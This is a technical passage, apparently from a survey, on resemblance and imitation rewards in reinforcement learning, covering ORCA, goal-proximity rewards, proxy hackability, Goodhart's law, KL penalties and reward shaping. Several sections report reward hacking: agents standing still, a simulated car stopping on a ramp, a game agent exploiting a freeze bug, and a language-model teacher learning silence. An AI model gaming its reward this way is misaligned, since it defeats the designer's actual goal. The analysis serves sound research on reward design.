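Coverage never falls. If it were the reward, an agent could shut the door, open it again and keep earning the full amount. The reward therefore combines coverage of everything before the last frame with the agent's present closeness to the last frame:

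$$r_t=C_{t,T'-1}\,P_{t,T'}.$$

The table applies this to the demonstration of the door at 40, 20 and 0 degrees, with $\lambda$ chosen so that $P$ is 0.1 at a distance of 20 degrees and 0.01 at 40.

| Agent's door angles | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 20, 0 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.101 |
| 40, 0, 20 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.201 |
| 40, 20, 20 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.201 |

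The agent that shuts the door after passing through 20 degrees earns far more than the one that slams and reopens it, or the one that stops halfway. But the reward is always positive, so if shutting the door ended the episode, an agent could earn more by holding the door at 20 degrees for more than ten steps.

Huey and colleagues state two propositions about this reward. The first is that, of two agents at subgoal $j$, one that has already covered subgoal $j-1$ gets more reward at that step than one that has not. The second is that an agent that moves closer to subgoal $j$ than it has ever been gets more reward than one that stays at subgoal $j-1$.

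The proofs compare the agents' coverage of subgoal $j$, then assume that the agent with higher coverage also earns the higher reward. This holds if $j$ is the last subgoal, but moving towards an earlier subgoal can take the agent away from the last one. Suppose an agent on a line starts at 0, and the demonstration's four frames are at 0, −1, 4 and 5, as if the agent had to fetch a key before going to a door. With $\lambda=1$, the agent earns $e^{-10}$ on the second step if it stays at 0 but only $e^{-11}$ if it moves to −1, which contradicts the second proposition.

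Fetching the key still earns more reward overall in a long episode. Once at the door, the agent earns 1 per step if it fetched the key and $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, if it walked straight there. But the agent may still learn to walk straight to the door, because it arrives sooner that way and fetching the key lowers its reward at first.

Something similar happened in a task where a robot arm has to pick up a stick and push a bottle with it. The arm started close to the stick, so it got partial credit for the early subgoals and learned to push the bottle without the stick. To address this, Huey and colleagues pretrain the agent with TemporalOT's reward, which encourages it to spend equal time on each subgoal, then switch to ORCA's reward halfway through training. On normally timed demonstrations, this raised the average score from 0.33 to 0.57.

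The reward also depends on what the agent did earlier, which its current state may not show. In the Meta-World experiments, the agent therefore also observes how much of the episode has passed. Elapsed time is only a rough substitute for a memory of completed subgoals.

### Results and remaining failures

For the main Meta-World test, Huey and colleagues left the first fifth of each demonstration at its original speed and sped up the rest five to ten times. The score is the number of steps an agent spends in a successful state, divided by the number the expert spends in one, so an agent that finishes sooner than the expert can score above 1.

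| Task | TemporalOT | ORCA without pretraining | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stick-push | 0.36 | 0.46 | 1.25 |
| Door-open | 0.08 | 1.60 | 0.89 |
| Door-close | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Window-open | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Button-press | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Lever-pull | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Door-lock | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Hand-insert | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Basketball | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
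| Push | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The average rises from 0.11 to 0.50, but the last three tasks remain almost unsolved. The best alternative, a simple rule that moves to the next subgoal whenever the similarity passes a fixed threshold, averaged 0.16, about a third as high. Bad timing doesn't explain all the failures, since ORCA scored only 0.12 on Push and 0.00 on Basketball with normally timed demonstrations.

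Without pretraining, ORCA did worse on normally timed demonstrations (0.33) than on the sped-up ones (0.49). One possible reason is that coverage is a product with one factor per frame, so a longer recording of the same behaviour can produce a much weaker reward. If the agent matches each frame at 0.95, coverage is about 0.13 after 40 frames and 0.002 after 125.

The second test used a simulated humanoid that has to move its arms into a given position without falling over. Each demonstration was a series of ten images between the starting pose and the final one. ORCA's agents spent an average of 43.3 steps in a successful state, compared with 6.55 for TemporalOT and 14.7 for plain optimal transport. ORCA did better without its pretraining on TemporalOT's reward, averaging 62.7 steps, because the agent learned almost nothing useful from that reward here. All these agents also received a reward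 for staying upright, so they did not learn from the images alone.

### What ordered matching assumes

ORCA can detect a completed subgoal only if the frames look different when the agent hasn't completed it. In Hand-insert, the arm has to put a brown block into a hole in a table of nearly the same colour. Fu and colleagues show an agent that copied the arm's movements but ignored the block. Huey and colleagues saw ORCA's agents fail similarly, following the general motion but missing details such as lining up the gripper with the object.

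The formula penalises this failure only lightly. Huey and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, so if the missing block adds only 0.01 to the distance, each affected frame multiplies the coverage by 0.99. After 40 such frames, the agent still has 67 per cent of the coverage it would have with the block.

A better measure of distance may require training on the task. Standard image networks gave noisy rewards for the humanoid, so Huey and colleagues trained a network to recognise joint positions from 9,038 labelled images. That network wrongly identified a falling robot as upright and gave it a high reward. They corrected this with a second network that lowered the reward for unfamiliar images. Here too, familiarity is useful for deciding how far to trust a different reward.

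Frames that look alike at different stages are also a problem. *ReGIL* (2026) picks several demonstration frames that resemble the agent's current view, chooses the latest, and aligns the agent's recent frames with the demonstration up to that point. Choosing the latest frame helps avoid matching the agent to an earlier, unproductive moment, but it could also credit the agent with progress it hasn't made.

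Ordered matching also assumes that every demonstrated step is necessary. If the demonstrator scratched their head before closing the door, ORCA lowers the reward of an agent that doesn't. Huey and colleagues acknowledge that an agent will fail if a demonstration contains a subgoal the agent can't reach. *MATCH* (2026), a method for robot navigation, instead adds up the lengths of the parts of a route that the agent covers in order, so skipping a part loses only that part's length. That suits walking to a place, but an agent that forgot the key would lose little reward if the key were a small part of the route.

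Finally, a single demonstration has to define the goal. Its last frame shows an arm posture and an object position, but not which of them matters. Fu and colleagues moved the goal between episodes and gave the agent only two demonstrations. In that setting, an agent that reproduces the last frame exactly may put the object in the wrong place. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) uses ORCA's score to choose the better of two stretches of behaviour automatically, so its training labels depend on the same assumptions.

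### Estimating closeness to the goal

A reward can also measure how close the agent is to finishing without requiring it to pass through each demonstrated frame. Lee, Szot and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity*, train a network $f$ to estimate how soon the expert would finish from a given state. For step $t$ of a demonstration that ends at step $T$, the target is

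$$f(s_t)=\delta^{\,T-t}.$$

With their $\delta$ of 0.95, the target is 1 at the end, 0.60 ten steps earlier and 0.08 fifty steps earlier. The agent's reward is the increase in this estimate, $f(s_{t+1})-f(s_t)$. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the difference between the last estimate and the first, so the agent gains nothing by waiting or by going back and forth.

The estimate can be far too high in states that the demonstrations don't cover, and agents learn to exploit this. Lee and colleagues therefore also train the network to output 0 for the agent's own states, and subtract a small penalty where five copies of the network disagree. In a test where a robot arm picks up a block, agents failed when the network was trained only on the demonstrations.

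The full method generalised well. In a maze of four rooms, agents reached the goal almost every time, although the demonstrations covered only a quarter of the possible starting and goal positions. Behaviour cloning succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, even though it was given the expert's actions. In the block-lifting test, the full method succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts, compared with 1.4 per cent for a discriminator on single states.

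The reward did poorly when a robot hand had to rotate a block. A different reward computed from the same network worked much better because it was usually negative and only success could end the episode early.

Training the network to output 0 for the agent's states is a problem when some of those states are on a better route. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) show this in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, using a grid where the expert can't move diagonally. The expert walks along the top row and down the right-hand column to the goal. The agent can take the diagonal, but the network learns to output 0 for the states there, so the agent keeps to the expert's route.

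Their solution is to find states in the agent's own episode where the network is confident and interpolate the values between them. Suppose the agent leaves the expert's route 20 steps from the goal and rejoins it four steps later at a point 4 steps from the goal. The three states in between count as 16, 12 and 8 steps away. With $\delta=0.95$, the estimates rise smoothly from 0.36 to 0.81, and the agent gets reward for taking the shortcut.

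Li and colleagues collected demonstrations on a real robot arm, using a joystick that could move the arm along only one axis at a time. Only their method found a diagonal path. The trained agent picked up the object in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for a policy that cloned the demonstrations. ORCA would lower the reward for such shortcuts because they skip most of the demonstrated positions.

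Rewarding closeness to the goal also requires assumptions. Lee and colleagues' method requires every demonstration to end in success and the state to contain information about the goal. Li and colleagues' method needs a specific goal state, which a running task doesn't have. The network also learns from elapsed time, so it could treat anything that changes steadily during a recording, such as a clock on the wall, as progress. *Subgoals as Compass* (2026) instead divides demonstrations into ordered stages, uses a vision-language model to estimate the current stage, and gives more reward for later stages.

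These estimates also depend only on the current state. If a robot has to tighten some screws and then fit a cover over them, the finished product looks the same with the screws loose, so an agent that skips the tightening appears to have reached the goal. ORCA's reward also depends on earlier frames, so it would be lower for this agent if the frame distance detects the missing step. In the diagonal example, the same dependence lowers the reward for a good route. The demonstration doesn't show which steps are necessary, so the designer has to know this before choosing between the two rewards.

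## What optimisation does to an imperfect reward, and what a task reward adds

Before training an agent, a designer can score recordings to see whether expert behaviour earns a higher resemblance reward than random behaviour. Suppose the agent in the corridor can also step back, and the predictor gives a backward step a probability of 0.1 per cent. An agent that stays, advances or steps back at random averages about −2.9 per step before the goal, while the expert averages −0.50. In 30-step episodes the random agent reaches the goal about 27 per cent of the time and the expert about 74 per cent, so the expert does better on both measures. But an agent that never moves earns a higher reward than the expert, averaging −0.22 per step, and never reaches the goal.

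The check misses this because neither the expert nor the random agent stands still for a whole episode. Training searches for whatever scores highest, which may be behaviour that nobody scored beforehand. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in language models, where strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in its evaluator's training data and the score stops reflecting quality. In the corridor, the agent doesn't need unusual states, because each step of standing still is common in the recordings and only a whole episode of them is new.

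### When two rewards never disagree

Skalse and colleagues looked for unhackable proxies. A proxy is unhackable if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward, so it is safe to optimise however training proceeds. Their main theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that rewards depend only on the current state and action, and that the set of possible policies contains an open set, which roughly means that the agent can adjust its action probabilities slightly in any direction. Under these assumptions, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

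If two policies have equal true returns but the proxy ranks one lower, a small enough change to the lower-ranked policy can raise its true return without changing the proxy's ranking. The two rewards then disagree about which policy is better. In a 30-step corridor episode, for example, an agent that stays at the start scores −6.7 on the proxy, and one that walks four cells and stops just short of the goal scores −12.2, though neither succeeds. If the second agent takes the last step in one episode out of a hundred, it succeeds more often than the first but still scores about −12.2.

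Considering only policies with nearly the highest proxy return, or only nearly deterministic policies, doesn't avoid the problem, because each of these sets also contains an open set. For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this result, which fails if the policies' visit counts all lie on one line. But the existence of such a proxy doesn't make a resemblance reward safe. In short episodes, the log-likelihood reward ranks standing still above walking straight to the goal, and both are deterministic policies.

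The theorem applies to a fixed predictor if the state includes any earlier frames the predictor uses, but not to a likelihood ratio, which changes as the agent learns. A proxy can count as hackable because of policies that training would never produce, so the theorem rules out a guarantee of safety but doesn't imply that any particular agent will fail.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the argument to agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. When the set of policies is large, such a model almost inevitably ranks a worse policy above a better one, even if the reward is correct. The robot arm that learned to pick and place in under 40 minutes planned this way, so errors in either its reward or its model could have led it to choose worse actions.

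### Goodhart's law and early stopping

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain geometrically how this happens to an agent. They treat a policy's discounted visit counts as a point in space. The points for all possible policies form a solid shape with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in which returns increase. Two rewards rank all policies identically if the angle between their directions is zero, after removing any part of the rewards that no policy can affect.

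Training roughly follows the direction in which the proxy reward rises fastest. If it starts inside the shape and the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, both rewards rise at first. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

Something similar can happen in a 10-step corridor episode. Suppose the agent starts by moving at random, and training first removes the backward steps, which lower its reward.

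| Behaviour | Resemblance return | Episodes that reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Stays, advances or steps back at random | −29 | 5% |
| Stays or advances at random | −8.0 | 62% |
| Never moves | −2.2 | 0% |

Removing backward steps raises both the return and the success rate. After that, the agent can raise its return further by advancing less often, but this reduces the success rate to zero.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often this happens in grid worlds, randomly generated environments and branching trees. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and mixed them to create proxies at different distances from the true reward. In 19.3 per cent of their experiments, the true return fell after an initial rise. The figure doesn't transfer directly to resemblance rewards, which designers don't choose at random.

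They also derive a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward is at most an angle $\theta$ from the proxy, and the latest training step moved the policy at an angle $\phi$ to the proxy. If $\phi+\theta$ exceeds 90 degrees, some possible true reward has fallen. Training should therefore stop before the first step for which

$$\frac{\tilde J(\pi_{i+1})-\tilde J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert} < \sin\theta\,\lVert \tilde R\rVert,$$

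where $\tilde J$ is the proxy return, $\eta_i$ is the list of visit counts for policy $\pi_i$, and $\tilde R$ is the part of the proxy reward that policies can affect. The left-hand side is the gain in proxy return per unit of distance moved. With $\theta$ at 30 degrees, training stops when this gain falls below half its highest possible value, and with $\theta$ at 60 degrees when it falls below 87 per cent.

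The rule prevented every fall in their experiments, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward, depending on the environment. It also needs a bound on the angle, which is hard to get for a resemblance reward without measuring task success. A designer who can measure success might as well use it to choose when to stop, as Han and colleagues did when they picked the best saved version of each robot policy. The theory also suggests caution about the nearly linear relationship that Ciosek found early in training on Hopper, since resemblance and true return are most likely to rise together at that stage.

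### Correlation under a base policy

A designer who has measured a correlation can still get a guarantee, as long as the agent doesn't move too far from the behaviour on which it was measured. *Correlated Proxies* defines a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Let $\Delta$ be the agent's average true reward minus the base policy's, and $\tilde\Delta$ the same difference for the proxy, with each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Then

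$$\Delta \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\tilde\Delta-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),\qquad \chi^2=\sum_x\frac{(d_A(x)-d_B(x))^2}{d_B(x)}.$$

Here $d_A(x)$ and $d_B(x)$ are the shares of time that the agent and the base policy spend on the state-action pair $x$. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ grows quickly when the agent spends much of its time on pairs the base policy rarely visits. If the agent visits any pair the base policy never visits, the divergence is infinite and there is no guarantee.

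The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, then subtracts $r$ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has variance $1-r^2$ under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, replacing the base policy with the agent can change the remainder's average by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from a gain in true reward.

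In this example, the base policy is the corridor expert, episodes last 30 steps, and the true reward is 1 for each step spent at the goal. The log-likelihood reward has a correlation of about 0.40 with the true reward, so it counts as a proxy. The table gives the quantities in the bound for three policies, with every quantity except $\chi^2$ in standard deviations.

| Policy | Proxy gain | $\chi^2$ | Proxy gain minus penalty | Change in true reward |
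|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the expert | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stands at the start | 0.30 | 6.5 | −2.0 | −0.56 |
| Walks straight to the goal | 0.21 | 2.1 | −1.1 | 1.39 |

An agent that maximises the proxy alone stands at the start. With the penalty, standing there scores much worse than copying the expert, but walking straight to the goal also scores worse, although its true reward is much higher. *Correlated Proxies* proves that this can happen even with a strong correlation. In some environments, a policy improves on the base policy under both rewards, yet the bound gives no positive guarantee for any policy it covers.

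The penalty is a kind of resemblance reward. *Correlated Proxies* estimates the divergence with a discriminator, much like the imitation methods that match an expert's occupancy. If the base policy is the expert, the penalty acts much like the entropy term that a plain log-likelihood reward lacks. The bound also holds for states alone if the true reward doesn't depend on actions, so it is relevant to expert state sequences.

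The experiments used proxies with known flaws. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was based on commute times. The pandemic proxy ignored the political damage from restrictions, and the proxy for insulin dosing put too much weight on the price of insulin. In a small grid world, a robot had to water tomatoes but also earned proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared watered. The table gives the true reward, with traffic and insulin in thousands.

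| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on action choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, $\chi^2$ penalty on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| Proxy, $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

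Optimising the proxy alone gave very bad results, even though all four proxies correlated with the true reward under the base policy. Penalising differences in occupancy mostly worked better than penalising differences in action choices, because small changes in insulin doses can add up to a very different blood sugar level. The results use the best penalty weight for each method, which the experimenters chose using the true reward.

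### More capable agents

A resemblance reward that works for one agent may fail for a stronger one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) designed nine flawed proxy rewards for traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the agents' abilities, mainly by changing the size of their neural networks. Five of the nine proxies led to a low true reward, and in four of those cases the agents' behaviour changed suddenly above a certain network size.

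In one traffic task, a self-driving car had to merge onto a highway. The designer wanted short commutes but used average speed as the proxy reward. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the ramp, which let the highway traffic move faster but meant the car never reached its destination.

Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between proxy and true reward, early in training and at the agent's highest proxy reward. The correlation was strongly positive in most cases, including some where optimising the proxy lowered the true reward. It was negative for only one pair of rewards, from the merging task.

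A Riverraid agent flew a plane and earned reward for surviving without shooting much. This reward generally worked well, since better pilots survived longer and scored more points. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game continued, so they collected the reward without flying, much like Mario waiting at the starting line.

None of the nine proxies was a resemblance reward, so the experiments don't show how often stronger agents would exploit one. They do suggest repeating any test of a resemblance reward after enlarging the network, training for longer or giving the agent finer control.

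### Staying close to trusted behaviour

We might expect resemblance rewards to be safer than other proxies because they keep the agent near behaviour that people trust. Human drivers don't stop on a ramp forever, so an agent rewarded for driving like them shouldn't either. Skalse and colleagues list imitation learning among the possible alternatives to optimising rewards.

A plain log-likelihood reward doesn't reliably do this, because it favours the likeliest behaviour over the expert's usual mix. A KL penalty does better. If $R(x)$ is the task reward for a sequence $x$, and $p$ and $q$ are the expert's and agent's distributions over sequences, then

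$$\mathbb{E}_q[R(x)]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_q[R(x)+\log p(x)]+H(q).$$

The right-hand side is a task reward plus a resemblance reward plus entropy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best $q$ is proportional to $p(x)e^{R(x)}$, so the agent reweights the expert's behaviour and does nothing the expert never does. The reweighting can still be large. If the expert does something in 1 per cent of episodes, and it earns a task reward of 5 while everything else earns 0, the agent does it in 60 per cent.

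In practice, the designer has only a model of the expert. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that staying close to such a model may not keep an agent close to the people it imitates. The problem comes from the direction of the KL divergence. Suppose the model gives a 1 per cent probability to a move that the expert never makes. This error lowers the expert's average log-likelihood by only 0.01, so training barely corrects it. An agent that always makes the move has an infinite divergence from the expert but a divergence of only 4.6 from the model, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

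Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised learner. The learner assigns a weight to every predictor that a computer program could implement, with shorter programs getting more weight. For each program that fits the data, another makes the same predictions until some new kind of event occurs, then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. If this second program is 20 bits longer, it has at least $2^{-20}$ of the first program's weight. After the event, the agent can therefore switch to maximising its reward with a total KL divergence of about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it continues.

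More demonstrations help very little. They rule out events that have already happened, but the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A real predictor is much cruder than this learner, so the theorem identifies a possible weakness but does not show how large it is in practice.

Their experiment used a language model, Mixtral, to imitate a conversation between a teacher and a student. The agent wrote the teacher's lines and received more reward when another model rated the student's replies as positive. It could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats in total per conversation. Agents allowed 20 nats learned to have the teacher say nothing, which led the student to send empty replies that earned a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silences used up much of the 20 nats, but after that Mixtral assigned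 a high probability to more silence, so the agent could continue with almost no further divergence.

GPT-3.5 judged Mixtral's own teacher better than the silent one in 89 per cent of comparisons. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the agents were silent about as often or more often, even though they diverged less per word. Cohen and colleagues note that the experiment doesn't confirm their assumption that high-reward behaviour is simple. But the silence resembles the dark-room problem, because each silence makes the next one more predictable.

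Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence is worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent under this limit makes an action more likely only if it maximises the agent's flawed reward, even when the model of the expert is perfect. With a limit of 0.01, the agent could put up to 1 per cent of its probability on an action the expert never takes.

They propose using several plausible models and giving each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one model predicts left 80 per cent of the time and right 20 per cent, and another predicts 60 and 40, the combined probabilities are 60 and 20. The agent asks the expert for help the remaining 20 per cent of the time. As long as one of the models is correct, an agent that stays close to this combination is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the expert. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation, and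 an agent that learns only from recordings has no expert to ask.

Distance from trusted behaviour is also an unreliable sign of failure. Pan and colleagues tested whether they could detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. One distance measure ranked a bad policy as more unusual than an acceptable one 89 per cent of the time in a traffic task, but only 45 per cent of the time in the pandemic task, which is worse than guessing. Each of the three measures tested did badly on at least one task.

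### How large a task reward has to be

If the designer can detect success, the simplest remedy is to reward it. In a 10-step corridor episode, standing still scores −2.23 and walking to the goal scores −8.05, so walking is better only if reaching the goal adds more than 8.05 − 2.23 = 5.82. Equivalently, if the goal reward is 1, the designer has to multiply the resemblance reward by less than 0.17.

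The threshold falls to about 1.4 in a 30-step episode, because the agent can rest at the goal without losing anything. If the recordings stop when the expert arrives and the model treats the goal like any other cell, the threshold is 6.9 however long the episode lasts. A designer who doesn't know these numbers can easily make the resemblance reward too strong. This may partly explain why adding VIPER's reward to a task reward lowered success rates on MetaWorld and ManiSkill.

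Expert state sequences can also supplement a task reward without becoming a reward themselves. In *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning with Expert State Sequences*, Guo, Chang and colleagues (2019) infer the expert's missing actions from pairs of consecutive states. The agent then learns both from the task reward and by trying to copy the inferred actions. On a simulated taxi task and eight Atari games, the agent learned faster than with the task reward alone, and the method tolerated noise in the expert sequences. Copying can still pull the agent away from the best policy if the expert was mediocre.

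### Potential-based shaping

Extra rewards that guide an agent towards a task reward are called shaping rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which ones never change the best policy. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Their theorem states that adding $F$ leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the environment and the original reward. Any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer makes further assumptions about the environment. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lack this form.

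Adding up the shaping rewards over an episode of $T$ steps shows why the theorem holds. Nearly all the potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The agent can't influence $\Phi(s_0)$, the potential of its starting state. The other term is zero if the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode, and it approaches zero if episodes never end and γ is below 1. Every policy therefore gets the same total from shaping, and the task reward alone determines which policy is best. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that no other form of added reward has this property, even if the designer knows certain things about the environment. The paper also covers potentials that depend on the action or the time.

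The corridor's log-likelihood reward doesn't have this form. Without discounting, staying in a cell would earn $\Phi(s)-\Phi(s)=0$, but it earns −0.223. With discounting, staying would earn $(\gamma-1)\Phi(s)$. Since staying earns −0.223 in all five cells before the goal, those cells would need the same potential. Advancing from one of them to the next would then also earn −0.223, but it earns −1.609.

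The designer can convert the reward by basing each state's potential on the resemblance reward the expert usually collects from that state onwards. The corridor expert collects about −2.50 for each remaining cell, so a cell $k$ steps from the goal gets a potential of $-2.50k$. Without discounting, the agent now earns 2.50 for advancing, 0 for staying and −2.50 for stepping back. The reward from the same predictor, which previously favoured standing still, now favours walking, and any goal reward above zero makes walking the best policy.

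An agent that stands at the start until time runs out must receive 12.5 on its last step, when the potential rises from −12.5 to 0. This gives standing still and walking the same total before the goal reward is added, even though it looks like a reward for failure. The agent also needs to observe the time so that it can tell when the 12.5 will arrive.

Not every potential gives useful guidance. If the designer instead uses the log-likelihood of the latest move as the potential, the theorem still applies as long as the state includes the previous position. But the first step forward after a pause is then penalised by 1.39, which discourages an untrained agent from exploring. The theorem guarantees only that shaping doesn't change which policy is best, and an agent may still take a very long time to find that policy.

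Once converted, the reward also can no longer define the task. Without a task reward, every policy would get the same return and the agent would have nothing to learn. Lee and colleagues' goal-proximity reward, the increase in an estimate of closeness to the goal, almost has the potential-based form. However, they don't reset the estimate to zero at the end, so agents get more reward for finishing closer to the goal. The reward can therefore work without a separate task reward, but an error in the estimate can change which policy is best.

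### When resemblance is part of the goal

Sometimes the designer wants resemblance for its own sake. An animator may want a character to reach a target and also to walk there like a person. If walking and shuffling take equally long, the task reward treats them alike, and potential-based shaping leaves them tied. The designer therefore has to let resemblance affect which policy is best, usually with a weighted sum:

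$$r_t=w\,r_t^{\text{task}}+(1-w)\,r_t^{\text{style}}.$$

DeepMimic, a 2018 method for animating simulated characters, compares a character's joints with those in a motion-capture clip at the same moment. It can add a task reward, such as one for hitting a target with a kick. Adversarial Motion Priors, from 2021, instead trains a discriminator on the state changes in a collection of clips, so the character no longer has to follow one clip in order. The discriminator rewards the character for moving in the style of the collection, and the task reward determines what it should accomplish.

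The gap between proxy and true reward is smaller here because resemblance is part of what the designer wants. The weights still matter. If the corridor's log-likelihood were a style reward and reaching the goal earned 1, the agent would walk in a 10-step episode only when $w$ exceeded 0.85.

Even pure motion imitation needs more than a familiarity score. In *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid on 20 motion-capture clips of walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching. They first trained a network to represent each state as a direction, with all states from one clip sharing a direction that differs from those of other clips. The humanoid then earned more reward when its current state's direction more closely matched the chosen clip's.

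With a perfectly trained network, every frame of a walking clip would earn the same reward, so the humanoid could get the maximum by holding a single pose. Rho and colleagues also ended the episode whenever the body moved too far from the reference motion. If this rule compares the body with the clip's current frame, the humanoid must keep up with the clip to continue collecting reward. The rule then enforces the order of the movements, because the reward doesn't depend on that order.

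The humanoid learned to imitate the clips and produced variations on them. Rho and colleagues then gave it locomotion tasks and commanded it to move in a particular style. It followed these commands better than agents trained with earlier imitation methods, which often lost the requested style while doing the task. Rho and colleagues evaluated the imitation by the body's distance from the reference motion in centimetres, a measure that doesn't depend on the network that supplied the reward.

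## Testing whether a score follows the task

Theory guarantees little about a resemblance reward, so the designer has to test it. Papers usually show that expert recordings score higher than random behaviour, that the score rises during a successful demonstration, or that agents trained on the reward do well at the task. A reward can pass any of these checks without tracking task success.

### Expert recordings and random behaviour

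Escontrela and colleagues first compared VIPER's reward with the task's own reward on expert and random trajectories. The expert trajectory's VIPER reward rose once the expert's movements no longer looked like random ones, while the random trajectory's VIPER reward stayed low. Across 40 trajectories, the VIPER return correlated positively with the true return.

This shows that the reward isn't just noise, but such a correlation can come entirely from the gap between very good and very bad trajectories. Suppose half the trajectories have true returns around 0 and half around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each half. The resemblance returns have the same averages and spread, but rank the trajectories within each half in reverse order. The overall correlation is still 0.92. An agent that reached the better half and kept raising its resemblance return would get worse at the task.

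In *Imitation by Predicting Observations*, the log-likelihood under FORM's model of the expert rose during training along with the true reward, which the agent never received. But the log-likelihood under FORM's other model, which learns only from the agent's own behaviour, also tracked the true reward. That model never saw the expert, so its likelihood may have risen simply because practised movements are more regular than untrained ones. The expert model's likelihood could therefore rise with the true reward during successful training without measuring task success.

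A designer can't judge the predictor by how well it fits the recordings. The training likelihood of FORM's expert model was a poor predictor of how well the agent imitated the expert. One likely reason is that this likelihood covers only states the expert visited, while the agent can reach others.

Suppose the corridor has a side room that no expert ever entered. Two predictors assign the same probabilities to everything in the corridor, including 0.1 per cent to entering the room. Inside the room, one gives staying put a probability of 1 per cent and the other 99 per cent. Both fit the recordings equally well. In a 100-step episode, walking to the goal scores −8.05 and standing at the start scores −22.3 under either predictor. Under the 99 per cent predictor, entering the room and waiting there scores −7.9, so the agent does that. Under the other predictor, it walks to the goal.

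### Scores that rise with time

Value-order correlation is a common test for rewards that estimate progress. It measures how closely the estimates for a video's frames follow the frames' chronological order. It is 1 if every frame scores higher than the one before.

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) used this test on GVL, a method that asks a model trained on images and text how complete a task is in each video frame. GVL shuffles the frames first, so the model can't get a high correlation by writing down rising numbers. Most of the 1,000 correlations in one experiment were high. In another, the researchers paired videos of 13 tasks with the instructions for all 13. The matching instruction gave the highest correlation on 9 tasks, and in many mismatched cases the model declined to give estimates. The results on the other 4 tasks suggest that a model can sometimes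 recover the order of the frames without being given the right goal.

A more basic weakness is that the test can't distinguish progress from elapsed time in a successful demonstration, because the two increase together. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a control that ignores the video and outputs the elapsed time. Its value-order correlation is 1.000, higher than that of any reward model tested.

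When a reward is given at each step, the test mostly shows whether the rewards are positive or negative. The corridor expert reaches the goal, but its running total falls by 12.5 on average along the way. Adding 2 to every reward would make the total rise at every step, whether or not the agent moved.

### Reward models that read an instruction

Unlike VIPER, many robot reward models now take a video and a written instruction, such as "open the middle drawer", and estimate whether the robot has done the task, how far it has got, or which of two attempts is better. One model can then serve many tasks. Liang and colleagues review 114 such methods. They exclude models that only predict observations, because those predictions describe what is probable, not whether the robot has completed the task.

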